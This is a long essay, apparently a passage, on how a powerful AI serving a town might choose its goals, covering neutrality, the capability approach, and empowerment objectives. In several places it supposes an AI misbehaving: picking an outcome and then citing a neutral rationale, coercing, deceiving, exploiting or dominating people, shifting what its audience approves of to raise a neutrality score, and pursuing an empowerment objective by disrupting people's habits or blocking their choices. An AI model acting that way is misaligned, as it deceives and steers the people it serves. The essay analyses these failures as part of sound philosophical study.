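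Weak accountability is another reason for a powerful AI to stay neutral. Voters can dismiss a government and courts can examine its reasons, but few of the people who depend on a private company's AI have any say in who runs the company. Neutrality of justification is also hard to enforce when outsiders can't identify the real reasons. Publishing an AI's objective would help only if the system actually pursued it.

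An AI also reaches further into people's lives than a state does, and can treat each person differently. Mang notes Quong's point that states can rarely distinguish between people so finely, so a policy meant to help some people also covers others for whom it is wrong. An AI could exempt those people, which would remove one objection to perfectionist policy. But it would then be judging everyone individually, and its mistakes would be much harder for others to notice.

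A capable AI would weaken the objection that rulers are too incompetent to promote the good. The arguments from respect and disagreement would still apply, because they don't depend on the ruler being wrong.

### The missing neutral default

Neutrality may still be impossible for an agent that arranges everybody's surroundings. George Sher argues that no government can avoid shaping preferences by non-rational means or giving people incentives, so doing these things on purpose does not in itself reduce autonomy further. Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, distinguishes influences that grow out of millions of free choices from those that a majority imposes. This distinction is useful in an ordinary society, but in the town the AI decides which pastimes to stock and which to mention first, so very little of what surrounds people would have arisen without it.

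Doing nothing doesn't solve this. Raz argues that strict neutrality may be impossible because whether someone is neutral depends on what counts as helping or hindering, and people can disagree about that. Suppose the town hall has 100 free hours a week, which the 900 want for cards and the 100 want for music. The AI could divide the hours in several ways:

- By the number of people: 90 hours for cards and 10 for music.
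- Equally between the two activities: 50 hours each.
- By need, if each musician needs three times as many hours as each card player: 75 hours for cards and 25 for music.

Each division can be justified without ranking either music or cards above the other. If the AI refuses to decide, the better-organised group gets the hall, which illustrates the point in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction favours the stronger side.

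A neutralist can reply that this refutes only neutrality of effect, and that the AI may use any of these rules as long as it adopts the rule for a neutral reason. That reply is fair for an official who can't foresee much. But suppose the AI knows that an equal division will lead 200 card players to take up music within five years, and that a division by numbers will end the orchestra. It could then pick the outcome it prefers and cite whichever neutral rationale supports it. The townspeople could guard against this by choosing the rule before anyone forecasts its effects. Raz concludes that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and a rule chosen this way would at least be more neutral than one chosen for its results.

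### Neutrality in language models

Developers of language models already face a version of this problem when users ask about politics. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, some of which conflict. For example, "uniform neutrality" gives everyone the same answer, while "reflective neutrality" mirrors each user's leanings. A system can refuse to answer, which is safe but unhelpful. It can also present every reasonable view, but then someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

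Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, try to avoid such judgements by asking people. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues. Some answers were the defaults of five models, and others argued for one side or gave each side a short paragraph.

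On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-sided answers scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the people they agreed with, so including both sides lowered scores less than might be expected. Default answers from four of the five models scored higher with liberals, and GPT had the widest gap, with 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Including both sides lowered approval much more on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

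This is good evidence that people who disagree can approve of the same description of their disagreement. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has to act, because a model can describe both sides' views in one answer but can't let both sides have the hall at the same hour. The measure also depends on what people already approve of, so a model could raise its score by changing what its audience approves of.

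Other recent evaluations also depend on a choice of standard. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts devised a flowchart that sorts prompts by type, applies different rules to each, and ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares two encyclopedias using eight criteria, one of which is to avoid exaggerating fringe views. Applying that criterion requires judging which views are fringe.

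### Boundaries instead of a shared goal

Some writers on AI would give up on neutral outcomes and ask only that an AI respect people's boundaries. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith 2024) starts from a thought experiment about an AI, "Clippy", that wants only paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. Many readers conclude that an AI must have exactly the right goal. Carlsmith replies that an AI which maximised happiness might also replace people with something that used their atoms more efficiently. He thinks both AIs lack respect for agents whose values differ from their own.

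Carlsmith then imagines a group of law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Liberals would leave them alone. They would also leave alone his character Jim, who watches bad television when Mozart might give him more pleasure. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere in such cases a "meddling preference", meaning a preference about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. An AI that respected boundaries would not act on meddling preferences, so the 900 could keep their cards.

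*The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, applies the idea to the choice of which technologies to build. It argues that maximising welfare and protecting people's freedom have usually led to the same reforms, such as the abolition of slavery, but may diverge when AI becomes powerful enough to pursue either to an extreme. The author worries that AI will favour welfare over freedom by default. He would rather increase the abilities of people living under common rules than aim a single powerful system at the best outcome.

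Boundaries protect people well against being steered, but we can apply them only if we know what belongs to whom. Carlsmith admits that property and taxation raise hard questions about this. They are especially hard in the town, because the AI supplies most of what people use. The AI could stop making playing cards without entering anyone's garage, so a rule against trespass doesn't settle what it should provide.

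Carlsmith also grants that respecting boundaries can lead to a bad outcome. If the paperclip lovers gained control of most of the universe's resources by fair trade, they would have violated nobody's rights, but he would still consider the result a catastrophic waste. *The Technology of Liberalism* compares liberals to plumbers, who install the pipes and let others decide what runs through them. Neither Carlsmith nor the paper holds that freedom from interference guarantees that people will do anything worthwhile with it.

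### Bringing up the town's children

The case for deferring to people's judgement about how to live depends on their having formed one. A four-year-old has wants but no settled view of how to live, and any upbringing will help form the view she later holds. The AI therefore can't stay neutral by doing what she asks. Leaving everything to her parents isn't obviously neutral either, because parents who love card games may teach her little else.

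Joel Feinberg argues that children have a right to an open future. Some rights that a child can't yet exercise, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, are held in trust for her until she is an adult. People can violate these rights in advance by closing off options before she is old enough to choose. If nobody teaches her to read, most careers will be closed to her by the time she is 18, even though nobody forbade her any of them.

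Taken literally, the right would be impossible to satisfy. An hour of cello practice is an hour she does not spend swimming or learning Portuguese, and a child who tries everything may never get far enough in anything to make a career of it. So the AI or her parents must decide which options matter most. A neutralist can justify favouring abilities that are useful in almost any life, such as reading, arithmetic and weighing evidence, without ranking the cello above cards. But much of her childhood would still be unplanned, and the choices about how to fill it will also shape her tastes.

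The adult cannot settle the question afterwards by approving of her upbringing either. Feinberg saw that this would be circular, since the upbringing helped to form the person who approves. She may be glad of her upbringing whether she was raised on cards or on music.

Boundaries offer less guidance with children than with adults. Carlsmith says parents may not abuse a child in their own living room, but that how much else they control is contested. A commenter on his essay objects that compulsory schooling and vaccination also cross a child's boundaries, so we need to make a judgement about harm to distinguish them from abuse. *The Technology of Liberalism* also accepts some paternalism towards children.

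A neutral AI could therefore do much to prevent stagnation before people grow up. It could give every child a broad education, even if no child or parent asked for one, so that each generation would begin adult life knowing about more than its parents' pastimes. But this justification no longer applies once the children become competent adults. If they can read music, understand geology and build a boat, and they choose to play cards for the next 60 years, a neutral AI must not try to change their minds on the ground that another life would be better.

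## Capability provision: supplying real opportunities and leaving their use to people

Unlike neutrality, the capability approach gives an AI a reason to keep expanding the opportunities of the town's children after they have grown up. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who proposed it in a 1979 lecture, and Martha Nussbaum, who built a theory of justice on it, judge how well placed people are by what they are really able to do and be. An AI that followed them would provide opportunities for adults as well as children, and each adult would decide whether to take them.

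### Fasting, starving and owning a bicycle

In this approach, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as reading, being well fed or taking part in politics, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen shows why both matter by comparing two people who are equally undernourished. One is fasting and could have dinner tonight, while the other is starving because she has no food, so only the person who is fasting has the capability to be well fed.

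Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, conclude that we need to know at least which options a person had and which one she took. If someone stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida, it matters whether she preferred Poland, couldn't afford the trip, or failed to get a visa.

An opportunity is real only if the person can use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses Sen's example of a bicycle, which gives most people transport but gives none to someone without legs, even if she is delighted to own it. Conversion factors are whatever affects a person's ability to turn goods into functionings, including health, skill, physical surroundings, and a society's laws and customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes two women who lack the capability to vote. One has the right to vote but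 lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport, and the other lives close by but risks violence if she votes.

Customs would be a problem even for an AI that could manufacture anything. If a man's town mocks men who sing, a free rehearsal room does not give him a real opportunity to sing in public without humiliation. To give him that opportunity, the AI would have to change what his neighbours think.

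### The capability set

Sen gave the idea a formal definition in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The capability set of a person $i$ is

$$Q_i(X_i) = \{\, b_i \mid b_i = f_i(c(x_i)) \text{ for some } f_i \in F_i \text{ and some } x_i \in X_i \,\}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_i$ is a bundle of goods, and $X_i$ is the set of all the bundles she could get.
- $c$ converts goods into their useful characteristics, such as a bicycle into a means of transport.
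- $f_i$ is one way in which she can use those characteristics, and $F_i$ is the set of all such ways open to her.
- $b_i$ is the combination of functionings she achieves as a result.

So $Q_i$ contains every combination of functionings she could achieve by choosing from the goods available to her and using them in any way she is able to.

Ruth and Tom, two of the townspeople, each have a bicycle and 12 tokens a week. A music lesson costs 2 tokens, and a return taxi ride to the workshop costs 4. $X_i$ is the same for both of them, and so is $c$. But Ruth can cycle to the workshop and Tom, who has a bad hip, cannot, so $F_{\text{Ruth}}$ contains a way of using the bicycle that $F_{\text{Tom}}$ lacks. With the taxi, each lesson costs Tom 6 tokens. If we count only the lessons they can attend each week, their capability sets are

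$$Q_{\text{Ruth}} = \{0,1,2,3,4,5,6\} \qquad Q_{\text{Tom}} = \{0,1,2\}$$

If both attend two lessons and are happy with that, they have the same goods, lessons and satisfaction. Only a comparison of what else they could have done will reveal the difference between them. The AI could remove that difference by giving Tom 36 tokens, repairing his hip or running a free tram.

Ruth's capability set is clearly better than Tom's because it contains everything in his and more. In other cases, counting options would be misleading. Sen points out that eradicating malaria from a region improves people's capability, even though it removes the "option" of living with malaria. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but improves almost nothing. So the value of a capability set depends on the value of the lives it makes possible, and somebody has to judge that value.

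### Contentment with very little

Sen and Nussbaum doubt that people's satisfaction can supply that judgement. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, health researchers surveyed people near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 in 100 widows did. Yet widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen's explanation is that they had learned to expect little. The survey supports him only when combined with separate evidence that the women were no healthier than the men. If he is right, an AI that relied on how people said they felt would have prioritised the widowers for medical care. According to Ingrid Robeyns, Sen concludes from such cases that no acceptable view of well-being can count a contented slave as living a good life.

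Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with preferences like these. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), starts from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Being unable to reach them changes the fox's preference without his noticing. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. He also expects an adaptive preference to reverse when the missing option becomes available, whereas a preference based on experience should last. An AI could use this as a rough check. If it brought a cello teacher to the town and 200 of the 900 enrolled, their earlier indifference was probably sour grapes. If only five had enrolled after ten years, it would be hard to say the same of the other 895.

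In *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating deprived people as if they had lost their autonomy, because many of them know exactly what they lack and are making the best of bad options. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that hinder such flourishing, and they would probably give it up if they could examine it in better conditions. Khader wants outsiders to work out any changes with the people concerned.

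A widow who ignores a treatable illness could easily have an adaptive preference by Khader's definition. Healthy, educated card players with friends do not, since their preference for cards does not conflict with basic flourishing. Adaptive preferences are therefore a good reason to supply medicine and schooling that nobody has requested, but a much weaker reason to supply cellos.

### How an AI could avoid both sides of the dilemma

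A defender of capability provision rejects premise 1 of the dilemma, which allows an AI only two sources of goals, and would have the AI base its goals on what people are able to do. If nobody in the town can read music, this AI would offer to teach people because they lack the ability, whereas an AI that serves requests would wait until someone asked to learn. Capability provision also goes further than Raz requires. In his view, the duty to support a practice lapses when nobody is devoted to it, but people can lack an opportunity that none of them has ever thought of using.

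The AI would not have to override anyone either. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's remark that people may leave a capability unexercised because "the choice is theirs". The AI's goal is for a card player to be able to take cello lessons, so it can meet that goal even if he turns them down. An AI that scored itself by the number of cellists would have a reason to make the card room cold or recruit his friends to persuade him, but this one would gain nothing by doing so.

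The AI also doesn't have to find out whether the card player's contentment is adaptive. The lessons give him a chance to discover that it is, and he can go on playing cards if it isn't. An AI could handle conversion factors better than a government can. Officials usually give everyone the same voucher, but the AI could notice that Tom needs a tram. It would use its knowledge of Tom to make more things possible for him, not to predict which offer he will find hardest to refuse.

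This is a strong case, but it assumes that the AI can decide what to provide without deciding how people should live, and that an opportunity will still exist if nobody uses it.

### Which capabilities to supply

No AI could supply every capability, and some capabilities would be dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article reports a dispute about whether "capability" should cover only valuable opportunities. On a value-neutral definition, the ability to kill or pollute is also a capability, so an AI using that definition would need a further standard for deciding which capabilities to provide. A value-laden definition includes such a standard, but someone still has to choose it.

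Sen refuses to write a fixed list of capabilities because he thinks a philosopher's list would ignore values that people may come to hold, and would settle a question that the public should decide through discussion and democratic procedures. *Sen is not a capability theorist* (Baujard and Gilardone, 2015) argues that the standard reading wrongly treats him as a welfare economist who adds up capabilities where others add up utility. An AI that found the best weights for capabilities and maximised the total would make the same mistake.

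Sen does not expect discussion to produce a complete ranking. The Internet Encyclopedia's article explains how people can still agree on some choices. In its example, adapted here to the town, four citizens think a unit of musical opportunity is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four prefer two units of health and one of music to one of health and two of music, so they can agree on that choice despite weighting music differently. But if the AI could add either one unit of health or three units of music, the citizen who weights music at a half would choose music, because three units of it are worth 1.5 units of health to her. The citizen who weights it at a third would be indifferent, and the other two would choose health.

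Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which London and Heidari (2023) reproduce in *Beneficent Intelligence*. Three are life, health and bodily integrity. Three concern the mind: the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional life; and practical reason, which includes planning one's own life. The rest are relationships with other people, contact with other species, play, and some control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee everyone each of these up to a threshold, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. According to *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), she does not derive the list from facts about human nature, and calls her approach "evaluative and ethical from the start". She therefore avoids an objection Hurka faces, that digestion is as essential to humans as reasoning, but her list depends on judgments about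 what is valuable.

She defends the list as a form of Rawls's political liberalism. It covers only what citizens need for a life worthy of human dignity, and she thinks people with very different religions and philosophies could each endorse it for their own reasons. Because the list guarantees opportunities, people are free not to use them. Someone with every opportunity for play may still choose to work all the time, and a person with enough food may fast. This is an effective reply to anyone who fears that the list prescribes a way of life, but it is less effective against a community that does not want its members to have certain choices at all. For example, parents who think their children are better off not knowing about other ways of life can't regard an education in "imagination and thought" as harmless.

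Richard Arneson objects that most of a person's capabilities, such as being able to trek to the South Pole, may make no difference to how well placed she is. To say which ones matter, we must appeal either to what she prefers or to some objective standard of the good. What people "could do" would then not be an independent source of goals, and Premise 1 of the dilemma would be true after all. He also asks why a government should stop at opportunities if it values them for what people can achieve with them. A perfectionist would see no reason to prefer a town with wonderful opportunities that nobody used to a neighbouring town where people had slightly fewer opportunities but much better lives.

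The best reply to Arneson's first criticism is that the standard can be much thinner than a theory of the good life. Practical reason and health are useful for nearly any plan, including ones people have not formed yet, so an AI can supply them without ranking bridge against the cello. Nussbaum can answer the second criticism by saying that a government owes its citizens respect as well as good results, and that some functionings lose their value when nobody chose them. Both replies work well for a short list of basic capabilities but become less convincing as the list grows. If the AI supplies cellos because musical achievement is especially worth having, it has gone beyond what nearly every plan requires.

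Sen's and Nussbaum's approaches therefore carry different risks for the town. If the citizens choose the list, as Sen wants, 900 votes could remove music from it, and what the AI provides would again depend on what people want. Adopting Nussbaum's list would prevent this, but the designers would have to defend their own judgement to anyone who rejects the list.

### Opportunities that nobody takes

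The music workshop could stay open for 100 years without a visitor. The card players' great-grandchildren would have the capability to learn the cello, at least in theory, but no one in the town would be any more musical.

A capability theorist can say that the workshop still benefits them. Like the person who fasts, they have a choice, and they could change their life of cards tomorrow. Their refusal is also more informative once the opportunity exists, because lack of access no longer explains it.

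By the third generation, however, it may no longer be a real opportunity. Someone who has never heard a cello and knows nobody who plays can hardly weigh it against cards. Conversion factors include information and custom, so capability theorists can require the AI to do more than keep the option available. It might put on a concert every spring, or make sure that everyone has tried several instruments by the age of 12. This still leaves the choice to people, as long as anyone can skip the concert. It makes a complete halt less likely, though people could attend every concert and still choose cards.

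### Abilities that need practice

Many capabilities also depend on skills that people lose if they don't use them. When we say that Nora "can" play the cello, we may mean that she could play a tune tonight, or that she could learn to if she wanted. The AI can give her the opportunity to learn, but she has to practise to become able to play tonight, and keep practising to stay able. In London and Heidari's version of Sen's formula, a person's skills are fixed at the moment of choice, but repeated activity changes them over time. So what people do this year partly determines their capability sets in later years.

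Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, explains why people need more than instructions and equipment to become skilled. They learn gradually, by making mistakes and correcting them, and usually need a mentor who shows them why the skill is worth having as well as how to perform it. People who learn a skill only superficially never come to value mastering it, so they have little motive to go further. When enough people stop valuing a capacity, it may atrophy across a society. Ferdman calls surroundings that interfere with this kind of learning "capacity-hostile", and thinks it is unrealistic to expect individuals to resist them by willpower alone.

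Ferdman also distinguishes particular skills, such as basket weaving and coding, from the core human capacities to know, create, form relationships and exercise the will. Losing a skill may be harmless, because people can put the time into another one, but the loss of a core capacity is always a reason for concern.

A town can preserve the opportunity to learn a particular skill if a few people keep practising it. A town of 1,000 might need only 20 cellists to keep teachers and an ensemble available to everyone else. The AI could pay volunteers to do this, as towns pay lifeboat crews, without judging what is good for the volunteers. It could also store recordings, and teach beginners itself if every cellist gave up. On Ferdman's account, a tradition revived this way would begin without a community that valued it, so the revival might be slow, but beginners would still have the recordings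 and the AI's teaching.

Volunteers can't do the same for everyone's judgement. If Nora lets the AI make all her decisions, 20 people who still think for themselves won't preserve her practical reason. If she loses it, she also loses much of her ability to decide which other capabilities to use. Nussbaum allows a government to promote actual functioning in some cases where a capability is vital to all the others, within limits set by respect for liberty. An AI could apply this gently by inviting Nora to attempt a decision before it answers. If she knowingly asked for the answer and the AI refused to give it until she had tried, it would be acting against her judgement for the sake of her abilities. So the AI can invite adults to practise and make practice easy, but to guarantee that they keep these abilities, it would have to give up the principle that people decide for themselves whether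 to use them.

### Children need functionings too

A child who declines the opportunity to learn to read will become an adult without that capability. Nussbaum accepts that we often have to require functioning in children if we want them to have the full set of capabilities later. The AI therefore has to make sure that a child actually eats properly, learns and plays with others.

This exception is easier to defend than paternalism towards adults, because its purpose is to give the child choices that she can't yet make, and it ends when she can make them. Deciding what a childhood should contain still raises the same neutrality problems as Feinberg's open future. The exception also gives the town a lasting source of development, since every generation has to start again. But the young will learn less from adults who have let their own abilities decay. If parents and teachers no longer read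 anything demanding, the AI will have to be the children's mentor as well as their provider, and the children will grow up seeing that no adult bothers to use the skills children are made to learn.

### From capabilities to conditions for AI

London and Heidari use the approach to state when an AI system may affect a competent adult and when it really helps her. They add the condition of the surrounding society to Sen's formula and work with three sets of possible lives:

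- $Q_i$, every combination of functionings the person can achieve.
- $Q_i^*$, the members of $Q_i$ that keep her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability.
- $M(Q_i, v_i)$, her "maximal" lives, meaning those that no other available life beats. Here $v_i$ scores a life separately on each of her considered goals, and one life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

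If a prime marks a set as it stands after the AI has acted, the action is permissible only if it meets both of these conditions:

$$Q_i^{*\prime} \neq \emptyset \qquad\qquad \forall b \in M(Q_i, v_i)\;\; \exists b' \in Q_i' : \; v_i(b') \succeq v_i(b)$$

The first condition requires the AI to leave open to her at least one life above all the minimums. The second requires that, for each maximal life open to her before, she still has one at least as good by each of her own goals.

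London and Heidari count almost any new option, such as being able to start music by speaking to a loudspeaker, as a benefit in a weak sense. They call a benefit meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or her maximal lives. Once she is above every minimum, they generally judge an AI's effects by her maximal lives alone.

This has the unwelcome result that the conditions protect the workshop only while someone needs it for a maximal life. For a card player whose goals are company and rest, a life with card evenings scores 8 and 9 on those goals, and a life with music evenings scores 6 and 3. No maximal life for him includes music, so the AI could close the workshop and still meet both conditions in his case. The 100 musicians do need the workshop, but if the last of them loses interest, the AI could close it. Above the minimums, then, an AI that followed London and Heidari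 would behave much like one that served people's idealised preferences.

Their account of paternalism is more helpful to the town. They describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the interference does him little harm. An AI might know people's goals better than any friend, but if it can speak to them at any moment, it can nearly always tell them the fact instead. By these standards, it would rarely be justified in interfering.

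They also define five ways in which a system can fail people:

- Unjustified paternalism restricts a person's options for her own good without meeting those requirements, as when a son installs a monitor for a mother who values privacy above safety.
- Coercion uses force, or threatens to make her worse off.
- Deception controls her choice through what she believes about her options.
- Exploitation steers her for someone else's material gain.
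- Domination, the most general of the five, exists when another party can get her to choose what it wants regardless of her own goals.

An AI that supplies nearly everything in the town could do any of these things without closing a workshop. London and Heidari note that the more people's plans depend on a system, the more vulnerable they become to it.

The model is meant to give designers a common vocabulary, not to be a program for an AI to run. It covers a single moment and holds a person's values fixed. An AI that had spent years making people fond of cards would therefore look harmless if we assessed it only by the values they ended up with.

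More recent proposals address some of these gaps. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* treats Nussbaum's list as a minimum for dignity and warns that expanding capabilities will not always increase flourishing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* measures value by how much something adds to people's durable capabilities to flourish, and does not let gains elsewhere compensate for falling below a critical threshold. Because the capabilities must be durable, a service that helped people today but left them less able next year would score badly. The theory is deliberately not yet expressed in equations, so an AI could not optimise it as it stands. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does propose an objective for an AI, using a measure of human power inspired by Sen. It needs no list of capabilities because it counts people's ability to attain a wide range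 of possible goals.

### How much to provide

Whether capability provision passes the two tests depends on how much the AI must guarantee. A low threshold would cover health, literacy, sound reasoning, and enough contact with other ways of living to know they exist. Nearly any plan of life requires these, so a low threshold passes the paternalism test as long as adults may decline what the AI offers. But it does poorly on the stagnation test, because each generation could reach the threshold in childhood and go no further.

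With a high threshold, the AI would have to maintain a rich musical and scientific culture in the town. People would then certainly be developing, but only because enough of them were playing music and studying science. If too few volunteered, the AI would have to lower the threshold or pressure people who had said no.

The most defensible threshold is between these. The AI would guarantee every adult a real chance to begin something new at any age. To do this, it would have to let people know what there is to learn, provide teaching suited to their abilities, and preserve skills that nobody currently wants. Adults would not have to use any of it. The guarantee passes the paternalism test if the range of subjects is broad and the citizens have a say in how much to spend on it. It fails the stagnation test, because the 900 could still play cards for the rest of their lives, and so could their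 descendants. But it does better than serving requests, because the town could start developing again whenever someone wanted to, even if the last cellist had died a century before.

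## AI objectives that widen human options

To provide people with capabilities, somebody has to decide which opportunities matter and how much of each to guarantee. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid that decision by giving an AI a formula that measures how much choice a person has and having it maximize the result. If this worked, the AI could keep adding options in the town without judging whether cellos are better than cards.

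The best-known formula is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

- $s$ is the situation a person is in now.
- $A$ is the sequence of $T$ actions she takes next, and $S_T$ is her situation after them.
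- $p(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that she picks each sequence. The maximum is over every possible way of picking, so it measures the control she could have, whatever she actually does.
- $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.
- $I$ is mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about her later situation that disappears once we know her actions.

Suppose Nora has a machine with four buttons that reliably bring her cards, television, a fishing trip or a walk. Her button press gives the most information about her evening when she presses each button equally often. Before we know which button she pressed, there are four equally likely evenings, or $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty. Afterwards there is none, so her empowerment is 2 bits. With eight buttons it is 3 bits, even if the four new ones only let her split pebbles on four different beaches.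 If the machine ignores the buttons and picks an evening at random, her evenings are just as varied, but her empowerment is 0 because her actions make no difference. It is also 0 if she has bound herself to play cards every night, since $\log_2 1 = 0$.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An AI that tries to give people what they want has to know what that is, and it can guess wrong. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that controls four doors. A person is heading for door C, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants B and opens only B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and leaves D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

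Researchers compared two assistants in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person and the assistant can move them. One inferred her goal from her movements, and the other maximised her empowerment. When blocks surrounded her in the centre of the grid, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials if the assistant was considering two possible goals and one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 55% if both were wrong, and to 50% if it treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes it put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference when one of the two possible goals was right. Maximising empowerment is therefore slower than inferring the goal from a good shortlist, but the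 delay is worth accepting when the assistant would otherwise guess badly.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on landing, and 33% of the time when its training included a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was based on how widely the craft's final positions varied under random steering, a rough substitute for empowerment, which takes too long to compute in such a game. The copilot still had a reward for landing, so the result is stronger evidence that empowerment can improve help with a known kind of task than that it could replace a goal altogether.

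Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach practical in more complex settings. They replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour and called the result "effective empowerment". They tested it with a simulated cook in three kitchens from a cooking game. In the most cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, one that inferred the cook's reward scored 39, and one that acted at random scored 69. Their assistant also came first in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins.

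They also proved that, if the AI looks far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach any situation, and it averages over goals spread evenly across all situations. Nora's goals aren't spread evenly, so an AI could do well by this average while mostly helping with things she'll never want.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a person types. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the result. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to fill in the predictable stretch and stop where she would have a real decision to make. They used another model to estimate each continuation's probability, then trained the assistant on the longest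 continuations that stayed above a chosen threshold.

In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen (78%) expected to enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. Participants may have preferred it because it left decisions to them, or just because it interrupted them less. Simulated tests help a little to separate these explanations, because they included assistants trained to give short suggestions of fixed length. A model playing the programmer solved more than twice as many problems with one of the empowerment assistants as with the best alternative.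 All of these tests used competition puzzles, where the goal is clear and nobody's way of life is at stake.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person could reach, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does. In Heitzig and Potham's version, a person's power is

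$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $g$ is a possible goal, $V(g)$ is the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. If she can achieve any of $k$ goals for certain, $W = \log_2 k$, as with Nora's buttons. Suppose $\zeta = 2$. Two certain goals give $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, but four goals that each depend on a coin toss give $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$.

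$V(g)$ accounts for human error, so adding options can reduce a person's power. With $\zeta = 2$, it is highest at about six buttons for someone who would choose the right one of two buttons 88% of the time, and at about 19 for someone who would do so 95% of the time. An AI using $V(g)$ would therefore not overwhelm Nora with choices, as an AI that maximised empowerment might.

Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small simulated grid where a locked door kept a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know what her goal was, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. They didn't compare this robot with one that had a different objective, and most of their other results are calculations from worked examples.

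### When a person wants fewer options

If the bonus for control was too large, the copilot in the landing game kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example, of a couple who can travel to far fewer places on holiday after having a child. An AI that maximised the couple's options would have a reason to discourage them from having a child. Wall's point that people have an interest in giving up some of their options applies here.

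Du and colleagues' remedy is to add empowerment to another reward and adjust its weight. This works when the designers know the task, as they did in the game. In the town, the designers would have to decide how much Nora's future options should count against her present plans, which is much of what the formula was supposed to avoid. Du and colleagues also suggest inferring people's goals where that is easy and using empowerment elsewhere. But Nora's goal for this evening is easy to infer, so such an AI would mostly bring her cards.

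Heitzig and Potham's proposed AI may ask someone to confirm an irreversible request, but it will eventually comply, because a choice the AI would never carry out isn't really open to that person. In one example, a patient person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time has to confirm twice. That calculation assumes the AI's objective counts only her present power. The AI would ask more often if its objective also counted her future power.

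In their analysis of self-harm, the AI can give someone a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. If she has 100 attainable goals while awake, a far-sighted AI withholds the pill unless the chance of her taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would agree with withholding it, but in the calculation the coma is bad only because it leaves her with a single attainable goal. The AI would have the same reason to keep her from a lifelong religious vow that fixed how she spent every day.

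Effective empowerment has a similar problem with habits, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about what a person will do. If Nora chooses among her four evenings equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she plays cards 85% of the time and does each of the others 5% of the time, it is about 0.85 bits. If she always plays cards, it is 0, even though all four buttons still work. An AI that maximised this measure would have a reason to disrupt her routine, and persuading her to choose her evenings with a four-sided die would work as well as interesting her in something new.

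### False beliefs about what is possible

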